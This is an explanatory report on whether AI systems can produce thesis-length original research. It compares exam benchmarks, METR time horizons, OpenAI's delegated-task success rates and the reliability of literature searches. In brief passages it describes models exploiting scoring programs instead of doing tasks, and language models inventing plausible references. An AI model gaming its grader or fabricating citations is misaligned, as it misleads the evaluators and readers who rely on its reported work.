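# Can AI systems produce original full-length research? The gap between exam success and sustained work

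## What an exam asks for, what a thesis asks for, and how AI scores on exams

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now score near the top of the hardest written exams. These scores are weaker evidence than one might expect that AI can also carry out original research of the length and kind that earns a doctorate. In an exam, somebody else has chosen the problems and knows how to mark the answers. A doctoral candidate has to find a problem, work on it for about three years, write up the results at length and defend them in front of specialists.

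### Models, agents and scaffolds

Nearly every AI system that people use for research is built around a language model, a program trained to predict text. This training enables it to answer questions, write computer code and reason in words. A language model reads and writes in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word, and its context window is the maximum amount of text it can take into account at one time. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, takes in up to 1 million tokens (about 750,000 words) and writes up to 128,000 (about 96,000 words), according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A long thesis of 100,000 words would fit into the window seven times but would be slightly too long for a single reply.

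An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, such as a web search or a short program, other software carries it out, the result goes back into the context window, and the model writes its next command. The software around the model, called the scaffold, supplies the tools, notes and instructions, and sometimes helper agents that work on parts of the task.

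Scaffolds can change a result considerably. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave ten problems in October 2026 to both OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra and ProofCouncil, a scaffold that uses the same model. Astra alone solved seven for $36, while ProofCouncil solved nine for $1,888. A score therefore depends on the model, the scaffold and the budget, and a comparison that mentions only the model leaves out part of the explanation.

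### Where the scores stand

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The best-known exam among current benchmarks is probably *Humanity's Last Exam*, for which Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects from nearly 1,000 specialists. They tested every submission on the leading models of the day and discarded any the models could answer, so low early scores were partly a product of the design. In January 2025 the best model on the full set, OpenAI's o1, scored 8.0%, and the models they tested often gave wrong answers with high confidence.

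Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025, which was a little early. *Watson & Holmes*, a February 2026 paper about another benchmark, put the top score on the public leaderboard at about 38%. The results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 74.2% for the November 2026 model of that name and 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic's 74.2% is a score "with tools", whereas o1 had no tools. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search and code, according to Anthropic figures that hugobowne reproduces in *Humanity's Last Exam*. If the gap is similar for Fable 5.2, tools account for about eight points of the rise and better models for most of the rest.

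Scores in mathematics have risen further. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the lower three tiers as ranging from undergraduate work to problems for an advanced graduate student, and the fourth as research level. Late in 2025 GPT-5 Pro held the Tier 4 record with 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*). Early in 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on Tier 4 and 50% on the lower tiers (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September OpenAI reported a Tier 4 score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

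Part of that jump comes from repairs to the exam. Epoch AI issued a new version in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems. A preliminary review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. Even a flawless mathematician would have lost marks on the old version. If a third of the old Tier 4 was unanswerable and GPT-5.4 Pro earned all its marks on the sound problems, its 38% becomes a little under 60%, so the rise to 98% is still large. There is also a conflict of interest, since OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to much of it. Epoch AI compared GPT-5.4 Pro's results on problems OpenAI could and could not see. The model did worse on the hidden problems in the lower tiers but better on those in Tier 4, which is not what one would expect if answers had leaked.

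### One exam question, taken apart

Phan and colleagues include a sample question about hummingbirds, which have a small oval bone on each side of the tail, embedded in the sheet of tendon that attaches a tail muscle. Test-takers must give the number of paired tendons this bone supports.

The question's wording already contains most of what a researcher would have had to work out. Somebody dissected hummingbirds, noticed the bone, worked out that it supports tendons and decided that the number of tendons was worth recording. Because the organisers prohibit open-ended questions, the contributor then turned this into a question with exactly one right answer, and had to supply that answer with a written explanation. An anatomist who knows the bird would presumably need only minutes to answer. Marking is faster still, because another language model compares the reply with the stored answer.

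FrontierMath keeps the exam format but uses problems that take longer to solve. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* estimates that a typical problem in those tiers takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take several days. Tier 4 problems can take weeks. The model can reason and run code for up to 1 million tokens. It then submits a short program that returns the answer, and gets one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise.

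Knowing that an answer exists helps exam takers a great deal, because they can treat each failed attempt as a reason to try another method. A researcher has to consider that the question may be badly posed, or that the available data may not be enough to answer it, and that it may be sensible to stop. Even First Proof, whose problems come from research mathematics, chose ones with known solutions of at most 12 pages.

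In some fields, examiners can set questions without knowing the answers. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduces a benchmark of 68 problems that were all still open in August 2026. Systems must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a mathematical proof), so nobody needs to know the solution in advance. The mathematician Thomas Bloom still selected the problems, and marking is still automatic.

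### What a doctorate requires

Universities have long kept exams and research apart. According to *A thesis isn't enough for a PhD* (Lemire, 2026), a PhD student usually takes a few courses, perhaps sits a comprehensive exam that few fail, and then writes a thesis. The exam checks that the student has a basic understanding of the field, but the degree depends on the work that follows.

Every UK doctorate, whatever its form, requires an original contribution to knowledge, which can be new research or a new application of existing knowledge. This requirement is set out in the *Doctoral Degree Characteristics Statement* (2020) from QAA, the national quality agency for higher education. The national qualifications framework, as reproduced in UKCGE's *About Postgraduate Research*, requires that contribution to satisfy peer review, extend the forefront of the discipline and merit publication. QAA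 adds that examiners may find the publishable material in only some parts of the thesis.

Candidates also need command of the field. The University of New England's *PhD examination criteria* lists questions for examiners, starting with whether the candidate understands the relevant literature and can appraise it critically. Later questions cover whether the methods suit the subject and whether the conclusions follow from the findings. Examiners must also consider whether the candidate has in fact tested the research question, which would make no sense as a question about an exam. A candidate can do a great deal of competent work and still end up testing something else.

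A thesis must also sustain its argument over the whole text, which in discursive subjects may run to 100,000 words. QAA notes that a mathematics thesis can be short, because the candidate may have found an elegant formula that solves an old problem, and the text explains how. A thesis in mathematics therefore resembles a very hard exam question more than a thesis in any other subject does, so AI results in mathematics should be applied to history or epidemiology with some caution.

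The last step is the oral defence, or viva. Normally at least two examiners, one of them from outside the university, question the candidate in person, partly to check that the candidate wrote the thesis and did the research it describes. Fawcett (2026), in *Rethinking doctoral assessment for a changing PhD*, gives another reason for keeping the viva: it lets candidates explain decisions that the written text does not show. Storey (2026), in *When AI writes the doctoral thesis*, wants the viva to carry more weight now that examiners struggle to tell AI text from human writing.

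University of Westminster's *What is a PhD?* (2024) judges a thesis by what "a capable, well-qualified and diligent student" can produce in three years with proper supervision. An AI system could therefore prove a theorem far more important than any in most theses and still lack abilities that an ordinary doctoral student has. The table lists the tasks of a thesis and how exams handle each one.

| Task | In a thesis | In an exam |
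|---|---|---|
| Finding a question | The candidate identifies something that is open, worth answering and feasible | The setter supplies it |
| Doing the work | The candidate chooses and justifies methods, then gets a result | Exams test this directly, nearly always on problems that have a known answer |
| Keeping on course | About three years, with dead ends and changes of plan | Minutes to hours for the system; First Proof allows 24 hours |
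| Writing up | An argument of up to 100,000 words | Usually a number or a line; First Proof also grades exposition and citation |
| Standing up to examination | Specialists question the candidate about the finished work | Absent |

Exams never test whether a candidate can find a research question or defend finished work. They do test staying on course and writing up to some extent, but at a small fraction of a thesis's scale. Evaluators measure duration separately, using the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

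QAA describes engineering doctorates in which an industrial partner, not the student, sets the topic. Even then, the student has to decide exactly what to ask and what would count as an answer, because a topic is much looser than an exam question. Phan and colleagues make a similar distinction. When the best model scored 8% on their exam, they wrote that a high score "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities".

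### Help, direction and autonomy

A report that AI did research can mean one of three things, and each needs different evidence. The AI system may have helped with parts of the research, such as a literature search or some code, while a researcher did the rest. It may have done most of the work while a person directed it, for example by choosing between approaches or rejecting a bad result. Or it may have worked autonomously, with no human scientific input after the initial instruction.

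An early test shows how small the step between directed and independent work can be. Soon after OpenAI launched its agent Deep Research in early 2025, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski asked it to collect published measurements of antibody levels after Covid vaccination, as he recounts in *The shallowness of Deep Research*. The agent asked which measure to extract. Answering would have turned the exercise into directed work. Kucharski instead told it to use its scientific judgment. It returned a thin table, although his own group's paper from the year before came with hundreds of suitable measurements. He concluded that he might use such a tool to check whether he had missed anything, but would not leave it to produce original research. The product is nearly two years old, so the result is weak evidence about current agents, but the distinction between directed and independent work still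 applies to them.

Announcements often leave unclear how much of the work an AI system did on its own. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists in a single sentence software migrations that the models helped engineers complete, electronic devices that they designed, and two open problems in black-hole physics that they solved. A reader cannot tell from that sentence who picked the physics problems or whether a physicist intervened.

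Those are separate matters, and "autonomous" covers only the second. When OpenAI released more than 300 mathematical results in October 2026, Frank (2026) pointed out in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* that humans had given the systems both the problems and the history of earlier work on them. Frank therefore calls the machines "directed". In this report, a system that works alone after receiving a problem and its history is autonomous, as the First Proof entrants were for their 24 hours, but its starting instruction may contain a good deal of other people's research.

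A PhD thesis also requires less independence than it sounds. De Montfort University's *Academic standards* define the PhD as the outcome of a supervised programme of research, and require students to show that they can do further research without supervision. An AI system that produced a good thesis with occasional advice from a supervisor would therefore match what students do, and requiring it to work without advice would set a higher standard.

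Kucharski objected to the comparison because his group trains doctoral students so that they improve. He argued that an AI scientist that always needed close supervision would be much less useful than a student, even if its first paper were as good. The systems have since improved a great deal, mostly because companies released new models. A student improves differently, by learning from one project how to run the next, but a laboratory that only wants the work done may not mind where the improvement comes from.

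## How long a task AI can finish, and how this is measured

The best-known attempt to place AI systems between an exam question and a thesis is the time horizon, developed by METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026. Nearly all the tasks behind these figures involve software, and a computer can mark them, so applying the figures to a thesis takes some care.

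### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts by timing people as they do tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names, take seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to write custom code for a graphics chip that makes a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster.

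METR times professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They get the same instructions and tools as the models, and several usually attempt each task. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours.

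Then the models attempt the same tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the evaluators choose a scaffold for the model and run it six independent times on each task, for over 1,000 runs in total. Programs score the results. METR's staff also look for runs in which the model exploited the scoring program instead of doing the task, and re-score them where necessary.

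The last step is to fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. METR (2026) gives the formula in a March note on its modelling assumptions:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the length of the task in human time, $h$ is the time horizon, and $\beta$ controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the $h$ and $\beta$ that best fit the model's passes and failures. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and $p$ is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by $2^\beta$, whether the increase is from one hour to two or from ten hours to twenty.

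For example, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025. The model's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds four times out of five, is only 27 minutes. With those two points, the formula gives a $\beta$ of about 0.58, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. The predicted success rate for a 40-hour task is 22%.

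An AI agent's time horizon is based on how long tasks take a person, not on how long the agent can keep working. An agent that succeeds at a two-hour task typically finishes several times faster than a person would. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and the agent's chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR looked at its results on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would therefore not have helped with many of the tasks it failed.

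METR also does not count separate jobs as one long task. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or many copies of a model could divide them up. Parts of a thesis, such as screening two thousand abstracts for relevance, can be divided in the same way, but its argument cannot. A result in the second year can make the first year's plan useless, and whoever continues the work has to know why.

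### From one hour to 27

The table shows how the 50% horizon of leading models has grown. The 2023 figure comes from *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), in which two statisticians reanalysed METR's data. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. The latest figure comes from METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

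| Model | When | 50% horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes | Nguyen and Fithian |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | about 50 minutes | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | Cotra |
| Best public models | November 2026 | up to 27 hours, on new tasks | Kinniment and colleagues |

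Kwa and colleagues found in March 2025 that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has been faster since. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put it at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months, compared with threefold a year before 2024. The post predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) would make up a sizable share of spending on computing power. That slowdown had not started according to METR's November figures, in which Kinniment and colleagues still report a doubling every 3.6 months.

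The models improved so quickly that METR ran short of difficult tasks. In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. A month later, Opus 4.6 passed so many of them that the 95% confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. For this reason, Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. By May, METR warned on its page that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

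The November update adds much longer tasks, and the 27-hour figure comes from those with checkable answers. Kinniment and colleagues found that models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

METR also added tasks that software cannot mark, and the results on these are weaker. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an account in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

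These tasks are closer to the parts of a thesis that exams leave out. Designing an evaluation requires deciding what is worth measuring and what result would settle the question. A researcher who cannot tell a good argument from a bad one will struggle to judge a draft, including their own. Training mostly rewards models on tasks where a program can check the answer, which probably explains some of the weakness.

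Models are improving at these tasks too. Newsroom America reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations and put the models of a year earlier clearly below it. It is unclear how a model can be above the bar when none of the designs was useful. Perhaps a design only has to be competent to meet the bar, but METR's staff would call it useful only if they wanted to run it. Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects trends on tasks of this kind to remain difficult to establish. The 3.6-month doubling time is for checkable work and should not be applied to judgment, which has no measured doubling time.

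### How far to trust the numbers

METR estimates a time horizon from a couple of hundred tasks, and it could reasonably have made several of its choices differently. In the March note, METR tested many alternatives on Opus 4.6, the strongest model at the time. Using other plausible curves lowered the model's 50% horizon by up to 35%. Using only the tasks METR keeps private lowered it from about 12 hours to about seven, mainly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a handful of public machine-learning tasks. When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks. METR thinks the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty and often doubles or halves the estimate.

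The logistic curve is also distorted by models' occasional failures on tasks of a few minutes that should be trivial for them. The curve assumes almost no such failures, so fitting them makes it flatter everywhere, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% one. METR demonstrated the effect by recalculating Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the hypothetical results were strictly better than the real ones, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. The distortion is greater for the 80% horizon, which is arguably the more useful number for somebody deciding whether to hand a task to an agent.

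The measurements of how long tasks take humans are also uncertain. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's guess instead. METR estimates that 80% of such guesses are within a factor of four of the true length, and that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three. Because of these errors, the tasks that appear longest are disproportionately ones whose length METR has overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. METR's rough correction would lower those horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

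*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. If the human times are systematically off by as much as individuals differ from each other, horizons rise or fall by a factor of 2.3. Including people's failed attempts, which METR discards, raises horizons by 28% to 47%, because a failure is a sign that the task is longer than the successful times suggest.

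The doubling time changed by less than 10% in each of these variations. This makes sense, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. An error that grows with task difficulty could change it. For example, ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, which cannot be checked with METR's public data. In that case, the hard tasks would look shorter than they are, and horizons would be growing faster than METR reports.

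Nguyen and Fithian question a different assumption, that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need to do it. They replaced METR's straight line with a spline, a smooth curve that can bend to fit the data, and this predicted held-out results better. The curve is almost flat between two and 30 minutes, so longer tasks in that range are barely harder for AI. Getting from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

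This is a reason to discount some of the growth between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when horizons were passing through the flat stretch of the curve, but not the growth since March 2025, because the curve is close to a straight line above 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge the exponential trend. But their data end with Claude Mythos in May 2026, so their analysis does not cover the new tasks behind the 27-hour figure.

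The criticism therefore casts more doubt on any particular horizon than on the fast growth. The true horizon for the best models could easily be half or double the 27-hour figure.

### What a 27-hour horizon implies for a thesis

Suppose a thesis takes 4,000 hours, or a little over 1,300 hours a year for three years. That is 148 times the 27-hour horizon, or about 7.2 doublings. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the best models would reach 4,000 hours in about 26 months, around the beginning of 2029.

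Moderate errors in the estimates of today's horizon or the length of a thesis change this date little. If today's horizon is half of 27 hours, models need one more doubling, which adds 3.6 months. If a thesis takes 5,400 hours instead of 4,000, that adds about seven weeks. The growth rate matters much more. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, the same 7.2 doublings would take over four years. Requiring higher reliability also delays the date. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons. If that ratio holds, models would need about another eight months to finish a 4,000-hour task four times out of five.

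Growth could also speed up if AI does more of the work of improving AI. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that METR, in a separate assessment in November, estimated that Anthropic was improving on clearly defined benchmark tasks 1.9 times as fast as in the past (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. However, the assessment was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

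The weakest assumption is that a thesis behaves like a very long METR task. As of March, none of METR's tasks was longer than 30 hours, so the extrapolation covers a range with no measurements. Direct measurement is hardly possible, because timing one person on one 4,000-hour task would take more labour than all 800-odd timed attempts in the original study. METR's tasks also have clear success criteria that a program can check, whereas a thesis passes when examiners consider it original and sound. The calculation therefore gives a rough date at which AI might have an even chance of finishing a software project the size of a thesis.

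The trend says nothing about why agents fail at long tasks. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has suggested a simple model in which an agent makes a fatal error at a constant rate. Its chance of still being on course then halves with every fixed stretch of work, much as a radioactive sample decays. With a half-life of 27 hours, the chance of finishing a task of $t$ hours is

$$p = 2^{-t/27}$$

This gives about an 80% chance of finishing a nine-hour task, an 8% chance for a 100-hour task, and practically no chance for a 4,000-hour thesis.

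In this model, the agent has about a 2.5% chance of ruining the work in each hour's worth of the task. To have an even chance of completing a thesis, it would have to make fatal errors 148 times less often. It could do that without making fewer mistakes if it noticed and repaired 99.3% of the ones that are now fatal. Success at very long work would therefore depend mostly on catching errors. This is consistent with Kwa and colleagues, who attribute the growth up to 2025 mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

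Ord's model and the trend are compatible. The model describes an agent with a given horizon, and the trend describes how quickly horizons grow as new AI systems are released. If both are right, the rate of fatal errors halves every 3.6 months.

The model assumes that failure is equally likely in every hour of every task, which does not fit the data very well. With a constant error rate, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that it was a fifth, and for Opus 4.5 it was less than a tenth. The logistic curve fits easy tasks poorly, which exaggerates the difference, but even when METR recalculated as though those failures had not happened, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was still well under a third of its 50% horizon. Agents seem to fail more short tasks, and finish more long ones, than a constant error rate would predict. GPT-5's results suggest that this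 is because tasks of the same length differ greatly in whether an AI system can do them at all.

METR's logistic curve, with a 27-hour horizon and Kwa and colleagues' ratio of five, instead gives a 24% chance of success at 100 hours, three times what Ord's model gives, and about 1% at 4,000 hours. METR also tried a more flexible version of Ord's model, in which the error rate can change during a task, and it predicted unseen results about as well as the logistic curve did. The existing data therefore don't show which curve is right for very long work, but all of them give today's models a very poor chance of finishing a thesis in one unaided run.

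### Delegated research and freelance projects

METR chose its tasks for testing, whereas OpenAI has published figures on work that its own researchers hand to agents. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

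The definition of the intern does not include a success rate. The Rundown AI summarises some rates from OpenAI's follow-up of 18 November, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026). In October, agents working without human intervention completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. An "intern" that can do some tasks of a few days therefore still fails to complete most day-long tasks without intervention.

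Part of the improvement may come from which tasks researchers gave the agents. The mix of tasks changed between March and October, and people who work with agents every day presumably learn what not to give them. The success rate depends heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model.

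OpenAI's figures on how much its researchers use agents are less informative. By September its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday, and by October the average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the measure counts running time, so an agent that spends all night on a hopeless approach adds as much to it as one that makes a discovery.

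The researchers' own opinions of the agents are mixed. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to the best agents. In interviews, researchers complained about agents' research judgment and about "AI slop". They credited humans with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that OpenAI's agent Codex had helped generate key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

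A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours looks low next to a 50% horizon of 27 hours. If that horizon is five times the 80% horizon, METR's curve predicts that a model will complete 87% of three-hour tasks. With the flatter curve of Opus 4.5, it predicts 78%. Both predictions are too far above 46% for rounding or luck to explain the difference.

Much of the apparent conflict between METR's and OpenAI's results may come from whose hours are counted. METR's timed professionals are new to each task, as a freelancer or a new employee would be. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some issues from METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who know their code and experiments well, a three-hour job might take an outsider 15 to 54 hours. A model with a 27-hour horizon would then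 be expected to succeed about half the time, which is roughly what OpenAI found. The multiple comes from a small set of tasks, so this reconciliation is only rough, but the two results need not conflict. The comparison also suggests that a third-year doctoral candidate, who has accumulated a lot of context, is a harder standard to match than METR's professionals.

OpenAI's tasks are also less tidy than METR's. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, and Kwa and colleagues made sure a person had completed each of theirs at least once. Nobody can guarantee that a research task can be completed, because the bug may be somewhere else or the experiment may be impossible with the available data. Kwa and colleagues also rated their tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the environment changes during the task, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. However,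 performance improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves of the tasks.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws a much harsher conclusion from OpenAI's data and similar data from Google. Naam calculates that, for the same models, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success and 41 times Google's. For the best models of September, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure, so that figure would be about 12 minutes.

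The comparison is useful, but the largest ratio is probably inflated. The 26.7 hours, which is for 80% success, was reconstructed from another index of AI capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's own report in November gives up to 27 hours at 50% success. Kwa and colleagues' ratio converts that to an 80% horizon of about five and a half hours, or 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The difference between insiders and outsiders can explain a factor of 5 to 18, and untidy or impossible tasks may explain the rest. Naam is still right that somebody who gives an agent real research tasks and expects METR's success rates will often be disappointed.

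*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is judged at least as good as a human professional's. Anthropic's November 2026 launch announcement for Claude Fable 5.2 reports a score of 41.3% for the model at high effort.

This percentage cannot be converted into a time horizon, because it covers projects of different lengths and kinds. It also reflects a different standard. A program that passes METR's tests counts as a success even if the code is untidy or badly documented, whereas a freelance client sees the whole product and may reject it for one visible flaw. A thesis examiner's standard is closer to the client's. METR has found that agents' success rates drop substantially when it scores their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. It also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across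 all the kinds of work that people pay for, so agents that do well at software will not necessarily do well at other work.

Progress on the index has nevertheless been very fast. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In Anthropic's table, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score about 21%. They were leading models only a month before Fable 5.2 scored nearly twice as much.

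## Knowing the field and finding a new question

METR, OpenAI's researchers and the freelance clients behind the Remote Labor Index all gave agents tasks that somebody had already chosen. A doctoral candidate usually has to find the task, which means knowing what others have done, noticing what they left open, and judging whether a question is worth three years of work and can be answered in that time. Agents can search the literature quickly and propose almost unlimited ideas. But when they have chosen their own questions, they have mostly produced competent studies of rather minor ones.

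### What counts as original

The word "original" can mean several things. An idea is new to a model if the model produced it and it was not in the training data. This matters to people who study models, but it is not enough for a doctorate, because the idea may already have been published. An idea is new to the literature if no earlier publication contains it. One earlier paper disproves this, whereas a search that finds nothing only makes it more likely. Importance has to be judged separately, because many ideas are new to the literature only because nobody thought them worth publishing.

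*Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that novelty should be judged claim by claim, because even papers that people consider highly novel usually repeat earlier work in some of their contributions. This approach makes sense for a thesis too, and it fits the British standard, under which examiners may find publishable material in only some parts of the work.

A reader can therefore test a thesis for originality by listing its main claims about the problem, the method, the resources and the results, and looking for an earlier publication that makes each one. The thesis is original if at least one claim survives this search and is substantial enough to publish. To test importance, the reader can ask what anyone would do or believe differently depending on the answer to the research question.

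### Missing papers and invented references

The simplest way a literature search can fail is by missing relevant papers. Kucharski knew his field well enough to notice how thin Deep Research's antibody table was. The table might have looked complete to someone who didn't know the field, because nothing in the text shows that a paper is missing.

A reader can test an agent's coverage of the literature by checking whether it found papers that a good search should find, such as those cited in a recent review article that the agent did not have. If the agent missed six out of twenty, it probably missed at least 30% of the relevant literature, because the papers that a reviewer already knows tend to be the easy ones to find. The reader can also ask for the agent's search terms and the list of databases it used. Agents often cannot read papers behind a paywall, and Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026),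 in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, ask what "new" can mean when the system claiming novelty cannot read part of the literature.

Language models also invent references, often with plausible titles and the names of real researchers. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares two large counts. Topaz and colleagues, writing in *The Lancet*, found 4,046 fabricated citations among 125.6 million references, or about one in 31,000. The share of papers with at least one fabricated citation rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues, studying four other collections of papers, estimated that about 147,000 invented citations appeared in 2025 alone. The counts differ so much that the definition and detection method must matter a great deal, but both rise steeply.

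Specialists in language technology have the same problem. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports invented references in nearly 300 papers from three of the field's main conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of them came from the most recent conference.

Identifying invented references takes some care, because genuine ones often contain mistakes. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) checked 464 suspect references in computing education papers by hand and confirmed only 30 as invented. At the one conference with data for both years, the number of invented references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

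These figures show that authors, referees and editors let invented references through. They don't measure the error rate of a current agent, because humans wrote the papers, using unknown tools in unknown ways. Checking whether a reference is invented is easy but tedious, and involves searching for the exact title and comparing the authors, year and journal. Checking whether a real paper supports the sentence that cites it takes longer, because somebody has to open the paper and find the passage.

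### Old ideas presented as new

A reworded old idea is harder to spot than an invented reference, because the text describing it may be entirely accurate. *AI hypotheses lag human* (2025), a news article reposted on a blog, mentions a study of 50 AI hypotheses from February 2025. Human evaluators judged a third of them plagiarised, another third partly borrowed, two mostly novel and none completely novel. The models that produced them are long out of date, but the problem remains, and most systems that generate research ideas now include an automatic novelty check.

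Liu and colleagues tested how well such checks work. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each of 95 recent machine-learning papers as four research proposals, disguised to different degrees. The lightest disguise changed only the voice, and the heaviest rebuilt the argument from a different theoretical starting point. Each check then compared each proposal with up to 20 papers, including the original, so it should have rejected all 380.

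They then removed the originals from the pool, so the proposals were new relative to it and any rejection was a false alarm. They also tested for false alarms with 400 AI-generated ideas that were absent from the earlier literature and that researchers later published at least in part. The table shows the results for four existing checks and for ClaimNov, which Liu and colleagues built themselves.

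| Novelty check | Disguised papers rejected, of 380 | Rejected after removal of the original, of 380 | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v1 | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

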